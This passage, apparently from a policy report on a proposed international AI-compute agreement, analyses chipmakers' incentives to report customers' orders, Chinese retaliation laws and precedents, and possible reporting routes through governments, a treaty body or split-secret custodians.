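Conditions in 2026 were close to this. TSMC (2026) reported that its August revenue was 53 percent higher than a year earlier. On an October 2025 earnings call, its managers had already said they expected dramatic growth in AI even if they had limited access to China, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

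ASML had even more warning of future demand. It ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than it had sold all year. Memory makers had placed 40 percent of them, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. By July 2026, ASML (2026) had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. It planned to raise its yearly capacity from about 65 standard EUV machines to about 85 in 2027, and was considering a similar percentage increase for 2028. Even so, Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported in October that planned supply would not meet demand in either year.

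A customer that cancelled its orders because ASML had reported on it would lose its place in the queue, and another chipmaker would gladly take that place. ASML was also short of immersion DUV machines, the type that matters most to Chinese customers, and planned to raise its capacity of about 130 a year by 30 percent. It could therefore probably sell some of the machines meant for China elsewhere.

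Shortage can also weaken the commercial case for reporting, because a forbidden buyer may offer more for scarce chips. If a front company paid 30 percent above the normal price, TSMC would earn $400 million on the order, compared with $225 million from the waiting customer. The chance of discovery would then have to be above 13 percent for reporting to be more profitable, even though the largest possible fine would rise with the price. However, an unusually generous offer is one of the warning signs that foundries already have to look for.

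### What a downturn would change

A fab costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy. If demand collapsed, TSMC could not replace the suspicious customer, and refusing the order would save only the materials and other costs of making the chips. If these came to a quarter of the price, refusing the $500 million order would cost TSMC $375 million. The full fine would then deter TSMC from staying silent only if the chance of discovery were above 37.5 percent, 15 times the threshold in the boom.

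ASML's recent history gives some support to this. According to its financial report for 2025, DUV sales in China were stronger than it had expected and made up for slightly weak demand elsewhere. China took 41 percent of the systems ASML sold in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A ban or boycott that year would have hurt ASML much more than one in 2026, when memory makers and foundries were competing for machines.

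The boom could end before a compute agreement begins. Nordqvist cautions that interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 is not an order, and that customers can change their forecasts before delivery. ASML's annual report warns that the industry is cyclical and that a few customers account for a high percentage of sales. If two of them cut their spending at the same time, ASML would have to take its remaining customers' complaints about reporting more seriously.

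The parties to an agreement could prepare for this by getting customers' consent to reporting while chips are scarce. ASML's customers were signing long-term contracts with their own buyers in 2026, and such contracts could include a clause allowing reports to a treaty body. A designer desperate for chips in 2028 would probably accept that clause, but might refuse it in a bad year when several foundries were competing for its business.

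### Why a large company might prefer to report

A chipmaker that reports alone gives its customers a reason to leave. If all its competitors have to report too, customers gain nothing by switching, and the chipmaker loses much less business. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument about export controls when it urged the US government to coordinate them with other supplier countries so that American companies could compete on equal terms. This is good evidence that companies want the same rules for everyone, but the association was trying to limit the harm from controls and did not ask for more reporting.

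Legal protection should appeal to companies too, since a clear duty to report would shield them from customers' complaints and from being blamed in hindsight. Companies facing fines of twice their sales also have good reason to want the details of the rules settled. The association asked BIS to publish answers to technical questions quickly, to reduce uncertainty about the foundry rule. It also asked whether "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory process a wafer evenly, count toward the limit of 30 billion.

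Reporting may also keep smaller rivals out. The compliance department that would cost ASML 0.04 percent of its sales would cost a company with €1 billion in sales 1.3 percent. Approval lists can have a similar effect. The association asked BIS to automatically approve the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies. This would save large groups work that a new competitor would still have to do.

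The association's comments on prototypes suggest that the foundry rule is most burdensome for start-ups testing their first chips, which have fewer lawyers to do the work than Nvidia does. Several customers often share one wafer to test their designs cheaply, and each may receive only a few hundred dies. The association complained that the rule created substantial work for every such submission. It asked for an exemption, with a limit of 10 wafers or 600 bare dies per user if BIS wanted one.

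There is less evidence that large companies want reporting as a barrier. The association represents more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, and it asked for exemptions that would also help small designers. ASML's alleged offer to Washington would be the clearest sign of a company seeking a monitoring role, but ASML denies making it. Large chipmakers would probably adapt well to a reporting duty and might later defend it against competitors, but little evidence suggests they would campaign for one.

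### Whether customers would leave

The association also claims that export controls have caused many customers worldwide to turn to suppliers outside the United States. It worries that engineers are designing American parts out of their products, and that foreign packaging companies would take over any work that approved American groups lose. It gives no figures for these losses. It says about 70 percent of the American industry's revenue comes from abroad, which indicates how much business is exposed but not how much has already left.

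Most of the better evidence also concerns bans. Seagate gained Huawei's orders, and Applied Materials feared losing SMIC's, because the customer needed a supplier that would sell to it, regardless of what that supplier told the government. The Bosch case is more relevant, because Bosch rejected a prospective supplier that insisted on the Huawei restrictions. But that supplier was asking Bosch to stop a sale, not just to let someone count it.

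ASML's executives have made the argument about China most forcefully. In October 2026, its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. At about the same time, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography companies were no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

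Both statements can be true. Chinese chipmakers have less reason to buy inferior domestic machines while they can buy good ones from ASML, and a ban would end those sales. Both statements also suit a company that wants to keep selling to China. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out anyway. If he is right, ASML would be protecting a market it will eventually lose, and reporting would make it lose that market some years sooner.

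Reporting would give Chinese customers less reason to leave than a ban would, since they could still buy the machines. But some would see a report to a treaty body as the first step toward a ban, especially if Washington received the data first. They would have less to fear if China belonged to the agreement and SMIC's Chinese suppliers also had to report.

TSMC is the only direct test so far of whether reporting drives customers away. It has had to report some customers' advanced chips to BIS since 2025, and its revenue has continued to grow quickly. This is mildly encouraging, but the reports leave out its largest customers, and those customers had nowhere else to get enough advanced chips. Until Samsung and Intel become much stronger alternatives, no one can tell whether chip designers dislike reporting enough to switch manufacturers.

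## Chinese retaliation against companies that report

On the earlier assumptions, which left out Chinese retaliation, TSMC should report a suspect $500 million order if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that someone will discover its failure to report. Suppose TSMC also sees a 10 percent chance that reporting would cost it three months of sales in China. If China still provides a tenth of its revenue, those sales are worth about $4 billion, or $2 billion in profit, so the expected loss is $200 million. TSMC should then report only if it sees more than a 45 percent chance of discovery.

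Whether 10 percent is a sensible guess depends on what Chinese law allows and on whom Beijing has punished so far.

### What the laws forbid

Under the *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), issued by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), officials can list a foreign company for endangering China's security or "development interests," or for breaking off normal business with a Chinese company in a way that causes serious damage. They can then bar the company from trading with or investing in China, fine it, and cancel its employees' work permits. Officials could easily decide that reporting a sale harms development interests, even though it doesn't break off any business.

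China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 covers people and organizations that help make or carry out foreign measures discriminating against China. Officials can freeze their property in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. A chipmaker could fall under this law if Beijing considered a duty to report such a measure.

The blocking rules, formally MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), are narrower. They apply when a foreign law stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. MOFCOM first used them on May 2, 2026, when it forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners that allegedly traded in Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026). A duty to report a sale does not prohibit the sale, so it should fall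 outside these rules. An American rule that stops Samsung from supplying a Chinese designer would be much more likely to fall under them.

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is the most important provision on data. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan, which is little more than half an hour of ASML's revenue from China. Officials can also close the business. The article covers order records at TSMC's plant in Nanjing but not SK Hynix's records in South Korea. Beijing claims Taiwan but can't enforce its data law there. A treaty body might not count as a law enforcement agency, but the law also restricts sending "important data" abroad to anyone.

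China added two decrees in April 2026, one of which, Decree 834, protects supply chains. It lets officials act against anyone who unlawfully collects supply-chain information inside China, and against foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions (*China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a translation and commentary by the law firm Zhong Lun). The law firm Debevoise thinks the second power could reach companies that refuse sales because of foreign export controls (*China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations*, 2026). Decree 834 also allows trade restrictions against international organizations that harm China's supply chains, so a treaty body could become a target.

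Decree 835 targets foreign laws that reach into China. Once the Ministry of Justice declares a foreign measure unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Officials can add foreign companies that take part to a new Malicious Entity List, and Chinese companies that lose money as a result can sue those foreign companies, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*.

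Beijing can also put pressure on a company by delaying its export licenses for raw materials, even if the company has done nothing wrong. China has required export licenses for seven rare earths since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, which would cover some goods made abroad with even traces of certain Chinese rare earths (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*). Officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory with at least 256 layers. ASML's EUV light source needs at least two rare earth compounds, according to PolicyCN's *Beijing tightens rare earth exports tied to semiconductors*, which summarizes a Caixin report.

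Beijing paused the October controls after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and in November 2026 it extended the pause only until January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until January 27 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). These short extensions let Beijing reconsider every couple of months.

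The table applies these tools to a company that reports a Chinese customer's orders.

| Tool | Report to a foreign government | Report to a treaty body that China has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Possibly, as harm to China's interests | The same |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Possibly, as help with a measure against China | The same |
| Blocking rules | Probably not | Probably not |
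| Data Security Law | Yes, if the data is stored in China and goes to a court or law enforcement agency | Unclear, though limits on "important data" may apply |
| Decree 834 | Only if the company collected the information unlawfully in China | The same, and China could also act against the treaty body |
| Decree 835 | Yes, once the Ministry of Justice declares the reporting duty unlawful | Yes, if it declares the home government's reporting law unlawful |
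| Controls on materials | No trigger needed | No trigger needed |

### Punishments for supplying information

TechInsights, the Canadian firm that found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor, is the clearest case of a private monitor that China has punished. China's Ministry of Commerce put it on the Unreliable Entity List on October 9, 2025, barring anyone in China from doing business with it or sending it data (Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025)). The ministry said that TechInsights and other listed companies had "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises." It also cited military cooperation with Taiwan and hostile statements, but did not say which company had done what.

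Five days later MOFCOM sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It said they had assisted a US government investigation into Chinese shipbuilding. MOFCOM suspended the sanctions in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with Washington. South Korean chipmakers almost certainly noticed the case, since it involved a large company from their own country and the stated offense was helping American officials.

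The first two uses of Decree 835 both concerned requests for information. The EU was investigating whether Chinese subsidies had given an unfair advantage to Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and JD.com, an online retailer. In May and August 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared some of the EU's demands for information unlawful and forbade anyone to help with them. *State Council Decree 835*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that in the JD.com case the ministry objected to what it considered excessive demands for information about activities in China, but did not try to stop the investigation itself. The ministry did not specify which demands were excessive. Suppliers and customers who receive such requests may also have to refuse them.

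The foundry TSMC can use its own records in Taiwan to count the dies it sold to a Chinese designer. But a treaty body would need information from inside China to learn who owned a customer like Sophgo or who would use its chips, and the ministry could forbid the customer to answer.

People who collect such information in China also take a personal risk. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for collecting data without permission, reportedly in connection with work on supply chains in Xinjiang. If a treaty body asked an ASML engineer to record how heavily SMIC was using its machines, the engineer would have reason to fear being detained too.

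### Micron and Nexperia

The two best-known Chinese measures against chip companies were unrelated to reporting. On March 31, 2023, China's internet regulator opened a security review of products from Micron, the American memory maker. On May 21 it announced that the products posed serious network security risks, which it did not describe, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The United States had sharply tightened its chip export controls seven months earlier, and many observers saw the ban as a response to those controls.

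Micron said that customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong brought in about a quarter of its revenue and that about half of that revenue was at risk. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because that business had never recovered, though it would keep selling memory for Chinese cars and phones.

China could do without the banned products because memory was plentiful in 2023 and other companies sold similar ones. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that Washington had asked the South Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's Chinese orders. A treaty's members would need an understanding of this kind to protect a company that China singled out, though it would mean asking the company's competitors to turn down sales.

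The Nexperia dispute moved much faster. The Dutch economy minister issued his order on September 30, 2025, citing concerns about the company's management. On October 4, MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products, blaming the Dutch government for interfering in the company. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but cars need hundreds of them, and the company sent about 70 percent of its European-made chips to China for packaging. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and estimated that the shortage would cost it about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. China began exempting civilian shipments in early November, after Xi and Trump met. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, but the fight over control of the company continued.

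AI accelerators are less exposed than Nexperia's chips to a Chinese export ban. TSMC packages most of them in Taiwan, and their memory comes mainly from South Korea. Beijing could interrupt the supply of their raw materials, but it couldn't block exports of the finished chips as it did with Nexperia's.

Neither Micron nor Nexperia had reported a Chinese customer. Disputes between governments hurt both companies, and keeping quiet about their customers would not have protected them. If Beijing mostly punishes companies for what their governments do, a chipmaker gains less from silence than the opening calculation assumes. R in that calculation should include only the extra retaliation that reporting causes.

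### What each company could lose

SK Hynix has the most production at stake. 정 (2026) reports in *美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권* that it makes 30 to 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi, and that Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND, the flash memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix also makes 20 percent of its NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel (The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China*). Both companies are upgrading their Chinese plants, according to a Russian summary of Reuters reporting (Kommersant's *Reuters*, 2026), so their exposure is probably growing.

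| Company | What it has in China | How much depends on it | What China would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian | 30–40% of its DRAM and about 20% of its NAND | Much of its DRAM supply, and 17% of the NAND sold in China |
| Samsung | A memory plant in Xi'an | About 40% of its NAND | 33.5% of the NAND sold in China |
| TSMC | A foundry in Nanjing | About 3% of its capacity; Chinese customers bring in about a tenth of revenue | Chips for cars, phones and appliances |
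| ASML | More than 300 DUV machines in customers' fabs, and well over a thousand employees | About 20% of its 2026 sales, partly from service | New machines, spare parts and repairs |

These plants matter to a compute agreement mainly because Beijing could close them, and less because of the chips they make. The plants in Wuxi and Dalian don't make the HBM that SK Hynix would have to report, and the one in Xi'an makes storage chips. The Nanjing plant is a partial exception because its 16-nanometer process is advanced enough to come under the American foundry rule.

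Closing the plants would hurt China as well. SK Hynix makes about 30 percent of the world's DRAM, so Wuxi alone accounts for about a tenth of world production. Samsung and SK Hynix together supplied half of the NAND sold in China in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 정 cites. Beijing could replace one supplier with some difficulty, but replacing both at once would be hard, particularly while the AI boom keeps memory scarce.

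That protection is weakening in storage chips. The Chinese company YMTC raised its share of China's NAND market from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese computer makers may eventually be able to manage without Samsung.

ASML would be the most awkward company for China to retaliate against. Expelling its engineers would hurt Chinese fabs just as the MATCH Act's ban on maintenance would. Chinese chipmakers also want more of ASML's machines than the Dutch government allows them, so a boycott would serve the US goal of limiting their access. China could more easily threaten ASML's employees, because Decree 834 lets officials stop individuals who defy a countermeasure from leaving the country.

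TSMC has less to lose from Chinese retaliation than the other three companies. It could give up its Nanjing plant without much harm to the rest of its business, and its halt of some advanced Chinese orders in November 2026 left Beijing with fewer sales to threaten. It also holds the figures that a treaty body would need most.

SK Hynix has to satisfy both the Chinese and US governments. It wants to expand its plant in Dalian and use the profits to help pay for two American plants costing about $45 billion, but the US Commerce Department has been slow to approve the equipment for the expansion.

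### Companies that obeyed Washington anyway

Chipmakers don't always let fear of Beijing decide how they behave. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, although Huawei had brought in about 14 percent of its revenue the year before. On September 19, China's Ministry of Commerce published the rules for its Unreliable Entity List. One of the two grounds for listing was breaking off normal business with a Chinese company, as TSMC had just done. The ministry doesn't appear to have ever listed TSMC.

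In October 2024, TSMC reported a Chinese customer, Sophgo, to the American authorities. A year later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) punished TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, for helping foreign governments but announced no measures against TSMC. Chinese chipmakers depend much more on TSMC than on TechInsights.

Other companies had similar experiences:

- Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped dealing with Huawei after the American restrictions, and both kept their Chinese plants.
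- China's ambassador warned in January 2020 that trade with the Netherlands would suffer if the Dutch government kept blocking the sale of an EUV machine. The machine never left, and ASML's Chinese sales grew.
- KLA, an American toolmaker, quickly stopped servicing advanced fabs in China when Washington told it to in October 2022, as The Diplomat recounts.

Reporting alone has also provoked suspicion. In 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for supply-chain data, people in the Chinese industry feared that the answers would help Washington choose targets for sanctions (Shen, in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*). China is not known to have penalized any company for answering, but the answers did not name customers, so Beijing had little to punish.

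Beijing has been willing to punish companies it needs less. China put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its Unreliable Entity List in February 2025 after MOFCOM accused the company of breaking off normal business over products from Xinjiang. In June 2026, MOFCOM put ten American companies on its export control list, mostly makers of drones and military equipment but also two rare earth producers (Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026)). The listing bars anyone in any country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to them. In August, after new American restrictions on Chinese companies, China listed six more American entities and called its response "overall restrained" (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)).

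As part of the August package, China stopped American certification agencies from carrying out some follow-up factory inspections for Chinese certifiers. A treaty body would also depend on inspectors, testing laboratories and small packaging companies, which are easier targets than TSMC.

These cases still don't prove that retaliation can be ignored. In most of them, Washington could threaten the companies with something worse, and they might behave differently if the request came from a treaty body with few penalties of its own. Beijing can also retaliate quietly, through slow customs checks or tax inspections that never reach the news.

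The threats have also become more explicit. In April 2026, MOFCOM promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act passed (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In November, the Chinese foreign ministry used similar words about the American chip rule (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). By early December, no Chinese measure against TSMC or Samsung over their halted shipments had become public, but only a few weeks had passed.

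### An agreement without China

If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and their allies agreed to count AI chips and China stayed out, foreign governments would be collecting the order books of Chinese companies with no Chinese official present. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that those governments would use the figures in the next round of export controls.

A statute at home would solve most of a chipmaker's confidentiality problems, but it would not protect the company from Chinese retaliation. It could make the company's legal position worse, because it would give China's Ministry of Justice a foreign measure to declare unlawful under Decree 835. A Chinese chip designer that lost business because of TSMC's report could then sue TSMC in a Chinese court, which could seize TSMC's assets in Nanjing. Zhong Lun describes a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company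 recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign company that had suspended payments because of another country's sanctions.

A statute should still help politically, because a company that its own government required to report customers' orders could tell Beijing it had no choice, while one that volunteered them could not. Companies could lower the risk further by reporting only from records held outside China, which would be enough for TSMC's accelerators and SK Hynix's HBM. If all the memory makers started reporting on the same day, Beijing would have to punish several suppliers at once or explain why it had picked one.

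Retaliation would affect ASML's records most. The company could list its machines in Taiwan and Texas without trouble, but its engineers collect information about the condition of machines in Chinese fabs while inside China. A treaty body without Chinese membership should probably not ask for that information. It could at least learn the number of machines in those fabs from the delivery records, which ASML keeps in the Netherlands.

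### An agreement that China has joined

Chinese law already allows for treaties. The blocking rules do not apply to measures provided for in treaties that China has joined. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data according to such treaties. Decree 835 depends partly on whether a measure violates international law, and the Ministry of Justice could hardly claim that a report China had agreed to does so.

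Even with these provisions, Article 36 would still require official approval before companies could send data from China, so the Nanjing plant's figures would probably go through a Chinese agency. Beijing could give one standing approval for the whole reporting form, as other countries would need to do under their own secrecy laws. China has done something comparable under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declares its relevant chemical plants to the convention's treaty body and has received hundreds of inspections.

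If the plants reported through a Chinese agency, Chinese officials could delay or alter the figures before sending them abroad. But TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan also has the figures for its Nanjing plant, and SK Hynix's headquarters in South Korea has those for its Wuxi plant. If the Chinese agency and the company's home government each sent the treaty body a copy, the treaty body could compare the two.

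Membership would also give Beijing a reason to want the companies to report, since TSMC's reports on Nvidia would be its best source on American production. Punishing TSMC for reporting would then make little sense. A Chinese official who wanted to cheat would be more likely to ask a company to leave a few shipments to a Chinese buyer out of its report, and could mention its plant in Xi'an or Wuxi as an implied threat. Such a request might be harder to deal with than an announced sanction because it could stay secret. Comparing reports on dies with reports on memory would help, since the official would have to persuade companies in both Taiwan and South Korea.

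The legal protection would cover only what the treaty covers. If the US government used figures that TSMC had reported for the count to put a Chinese designer on the Entity List, China could argue that the exemption no longer applied, and it might blame TSMC as well as the United States. The agreement would need to forbid members from using the reports for their own export controls. The United States would find that hard to accept, because a report that exposed another case like Sophgo's would also be evidence of an export violation.

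China could also join the agreement and later leave. The treaty body would by then hold several years of records of Chinese companies' orders, and reporting that had been legal in China might become illegal as soon as the country left. Negotiators could reduce these risks with a notice period, during which the exemptions would stay in force, and a rule protecting companies from punishment for anything they had reported while China was a member.

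## Passing company data to a treaty body

A compute agreement would not by itself oblige TSMC to report to the treaty body, because treaties bind states. Each home government would first have to pass a statute that turned the agreement into duties for its companies. The statute would also have to specify whether companies send their figures to a ministry, the treaty body or an independent custodian.

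### From treaty to statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997 with the United States as a member. Congress passed a statute to implement it 18 months later. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the statute lets the government require private companies to submit declarations and reports and to admit inspectors. The Commerce Department published its detailed rules at the end of December 1999, 32 months after the treaty took effect. Until then, the government had not told most American chemical companies what to declare.

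Other countries took longer to pass laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reported that by July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect, 128 members had laws covering all the basic measures and 32 had no such laws (OPCW, 2024).

A compute agreement couldn't wait that long, but it would need far fewer legislatures to act. Nearly all the relevant companies are based in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Negotiators could delay the agreement's start until all six had passed their statutes.

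Each statute would have to specify what a company is liable for. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how American export rules handle this. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the buyer meant to divert them. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. A reporting statute could treat TSMC the same way, making it liable for its own count of dies and for any warning signs it ignored, but not for what a buyer did a year later.

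### Reporting through the home government

British chemical companies report to their government, which sends annual declarations to the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make these declarations, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) notes.

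Under a chip agreement, TSMC would tell the Taiwanese government how many wafers and good dies it had produced and who the buyers were. The government would check the figures and forward the full report or a summary to the treaty body. TSMC would deal with officials it knows, under a law that Taiwanese courts enforce. If it lied, Taiwan could prosecute it, and the other treaty members could hold Taiwan responsible.

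The drawback is that a government can change the figures before they reach the treaty body. In the earlier example, a foundry made 480,000 good dies and reported 448,000. If the foundry had reported honestly and an official had altered the report, the treaty body would see the same false number and would probably suspect the foundry.

Syria made false declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For more than 11 years, OPCW staff tried to clear up the gaps in its declaration of its chemical weapons, which they consistently found to be inaccurate and incomplete (OPCW, 2026).

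A simple safeguard would catch officials who alter a company's report. When TSMC filed its report with the government, it could also send the treaty body a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing a single digit of the report would produce a completely different hash. Nobody could read the report from the hash, but if the treaty body later obtained the report, it could check whether the two matched. TSMC would need to add a long random number to the report before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could try every plausible die count until one produced the same hash. The hash would not help if TSMC and the government had agreed on a false number in advance.

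Nuclear exports offer a closer model for shipments between countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and since 1997 it has offered states an Additional Protocol that gives it more information. Under the protocol, a state reports its exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter, including the type, quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details. South Korea could report SK Hynix's shipments to Taiwanese packaging plants in the same way, and Taiwan could confirm them.

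But the protocol is too slow for chips. A state has 60 days after the end of the quarter to report, and the importing state has another 60 days to answer a request for confirmation. A shipment that left a factory on the first day of a quarter could therefore go unconfirmed for seven months. The export reports also leave out equipment that stays in the country, as most of TSMC's dies do until after packaging. And the five recognized nuclear powers accept narrower duties than other states, whereas the most powerful members of a compute agreement would need the closest monitoring.

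### Reporting directly to the treaty body

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Global Compute Supply Registry." Chipmakers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors from that body or from national regulators would compare the entries with fab logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records.

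If chipmakers reported directly to a treaty body, no ministry could alter the figures on the way, but the body would have no police or courts. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest penalties including fines, market bans and the loss of export privileges, all of which governments would have to impose. If Taiwan declined to punish TSMC for a false report, the other members could threaten to stop buying the company's chips, but doing so would hurt them at least as much as it hurt TSMC.

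China would have its own objections to the registry. The group that defines which chips count would draw its members from the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Governments could also use the entries to refuse export licenses, a use that an agreement with China would probably have to forbid.

Direct reporting has one advantage for Taiwan. Beijing might object if a Taiwanese ministry filed declarations as though it represented a state, but would have less reason to object if a company filed them. Some companies already report directly to the IAEA, with their governments' agreement, about suspicious inquiries for nuclear-related goods, including orders they turned down.

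The best-known case of a company handing foreign customers' data to a government involves SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain messages from SWIFT's American data center to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT complied for almost five years before newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator then found that the company had broken European data protection rules.

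SWIFT later reorganized its network so that messages within Europe stayed there, and the US Treasury needed the EU's consent to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010. The second, which took effect that August, works in stages:

- The Treasury sends its request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
- Europol checks that the request is justified and as narrow as possible.
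- SWIFT hands over the data, usually in bulk.
- Analysts may search the data only if they already have evidence linking the target to terrorism.
- Overseers, including some whom the EU appoints, can block a search.

The outside checks were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the Treasury's written requests were too vague to assess, but Europol had approved them anyway, relying partly on spoken explanations. A treaty body's overseers would need the reasons for each request in writing.

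Passing chip data to a treaty body would be harder than passing SWIFT's payment data to the US Treasury. SWIFT had little opportunity or reason to falsify payment messages because banks write them, but a foundry counts its own dies and could misreport the number. The Treasury was looking for a small number of criminals, while a treaty body would be counting the purchases of companies as large as SWIFT, which could use good lawyers to contest disclosure. TSMC would also have to satisfy both Washington and Beijing, whereas SWIFT dealt with two friendly governments.

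### Reporting to a custodian

As a go-between, the custodian would answer only questions that the members had agreed on, such as:

- Did the memory makers deliver at least 3 percent more stacks than the reported dies required?
- How many AI chips went to buyers headquartered in each member country?
- Which countries are home to designers that ordered a large die for the first time?

Questions that are harmless on their own can reveal a company's orders when combined. If the treaty body asked how many chips all Chinese buyers received, and then how many all Chinese buyers except ByteDance received, it could subtract one answer from the other to find ByteDance's total. The custodian would have to keep a record of past questions and refuse any new question that, combined with earlier answers, would single out a company without good reason.

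The members could divide the work between two custodians, one that China trusts and one that the United States trusts, to guard against spies and a host government that demands the data. Each company would split its figure into two numbers, each meaningless without the other, and send one to each custodian.

The foundry's report on the earlier order implies 1,792,000 memory stacks. The foundry picks a random number, 5,310,448, for custodian A and sends custodian B the remainder, −3,518,448. The memory makers, treated here as one company, delivered 1,920,000 stacks. They send 2,204,117 to A and −284,117 to B. Each custodian subtracts the foundry's number from the memory makers' number, so A gets −3,106,331 and B gets 3,234,331. The two results add up to 128,000, the number of surplus stacks, but neither custodian has learned the size of the order. In practice the random numbers would come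 from a much wider range, so that neither custodian could infer anything about the totals from the numbers it received.

This method protects the figures from the custodians, but it can't correct a figure that was false when the company sent it. A dishonest custodian could also change its result, so both would have to keep records that an auditor could check.

| Route | What the treaty body receives | Who could alter or withhold the figures | Who answers for a false report |
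|---|---|---|---|
| Through the home government | Full reports or national totals | The company, then its government | The company under domestic law, and the state under the treaty |
| Directly from the company | Full reports | The company, perhaps under pressure from a government | The company, if its home government enforces the statute |
| Through a custodian | Answers to set questions | The company, the custodian's staff or the host country | The company for its figures, and the custodian for its answers |

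The most practical arrangement may be for a company to send the same figures to both its home government, which can punish it for lying, and the custodians, which would notice if the government's version differed.

### Who would monitor production under the 2025 draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on home governments. National authorities would collect complete sales records for the previous few years from chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. International inspectors could check samples of these records.

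An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would have a division for chip tracking and manufacturing. Article VI has the technical body coordinate the monitoring of chip plants. But under Article X, member countries carry out inspections and monitoring with their own staff and intelligence services, while the technical body sets standards and receives declarations. The inspectors in a TSMC fab might therefore be American and Chinese officials. The draft expressly requires inspectors from both countries to be present for large training runs, but it does not settle who would inspect fabs.

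The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. This might persuade China that nobody was hiding American figures. It would also give Beijing the customer records of SK Hynix, which competes with the Chinese company CXMT, and give Washington Huawei's orders. The draft tells the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but the body could not protect them from the two governments most interested in them. A custodian could withhold names only if it were outside the technical body.

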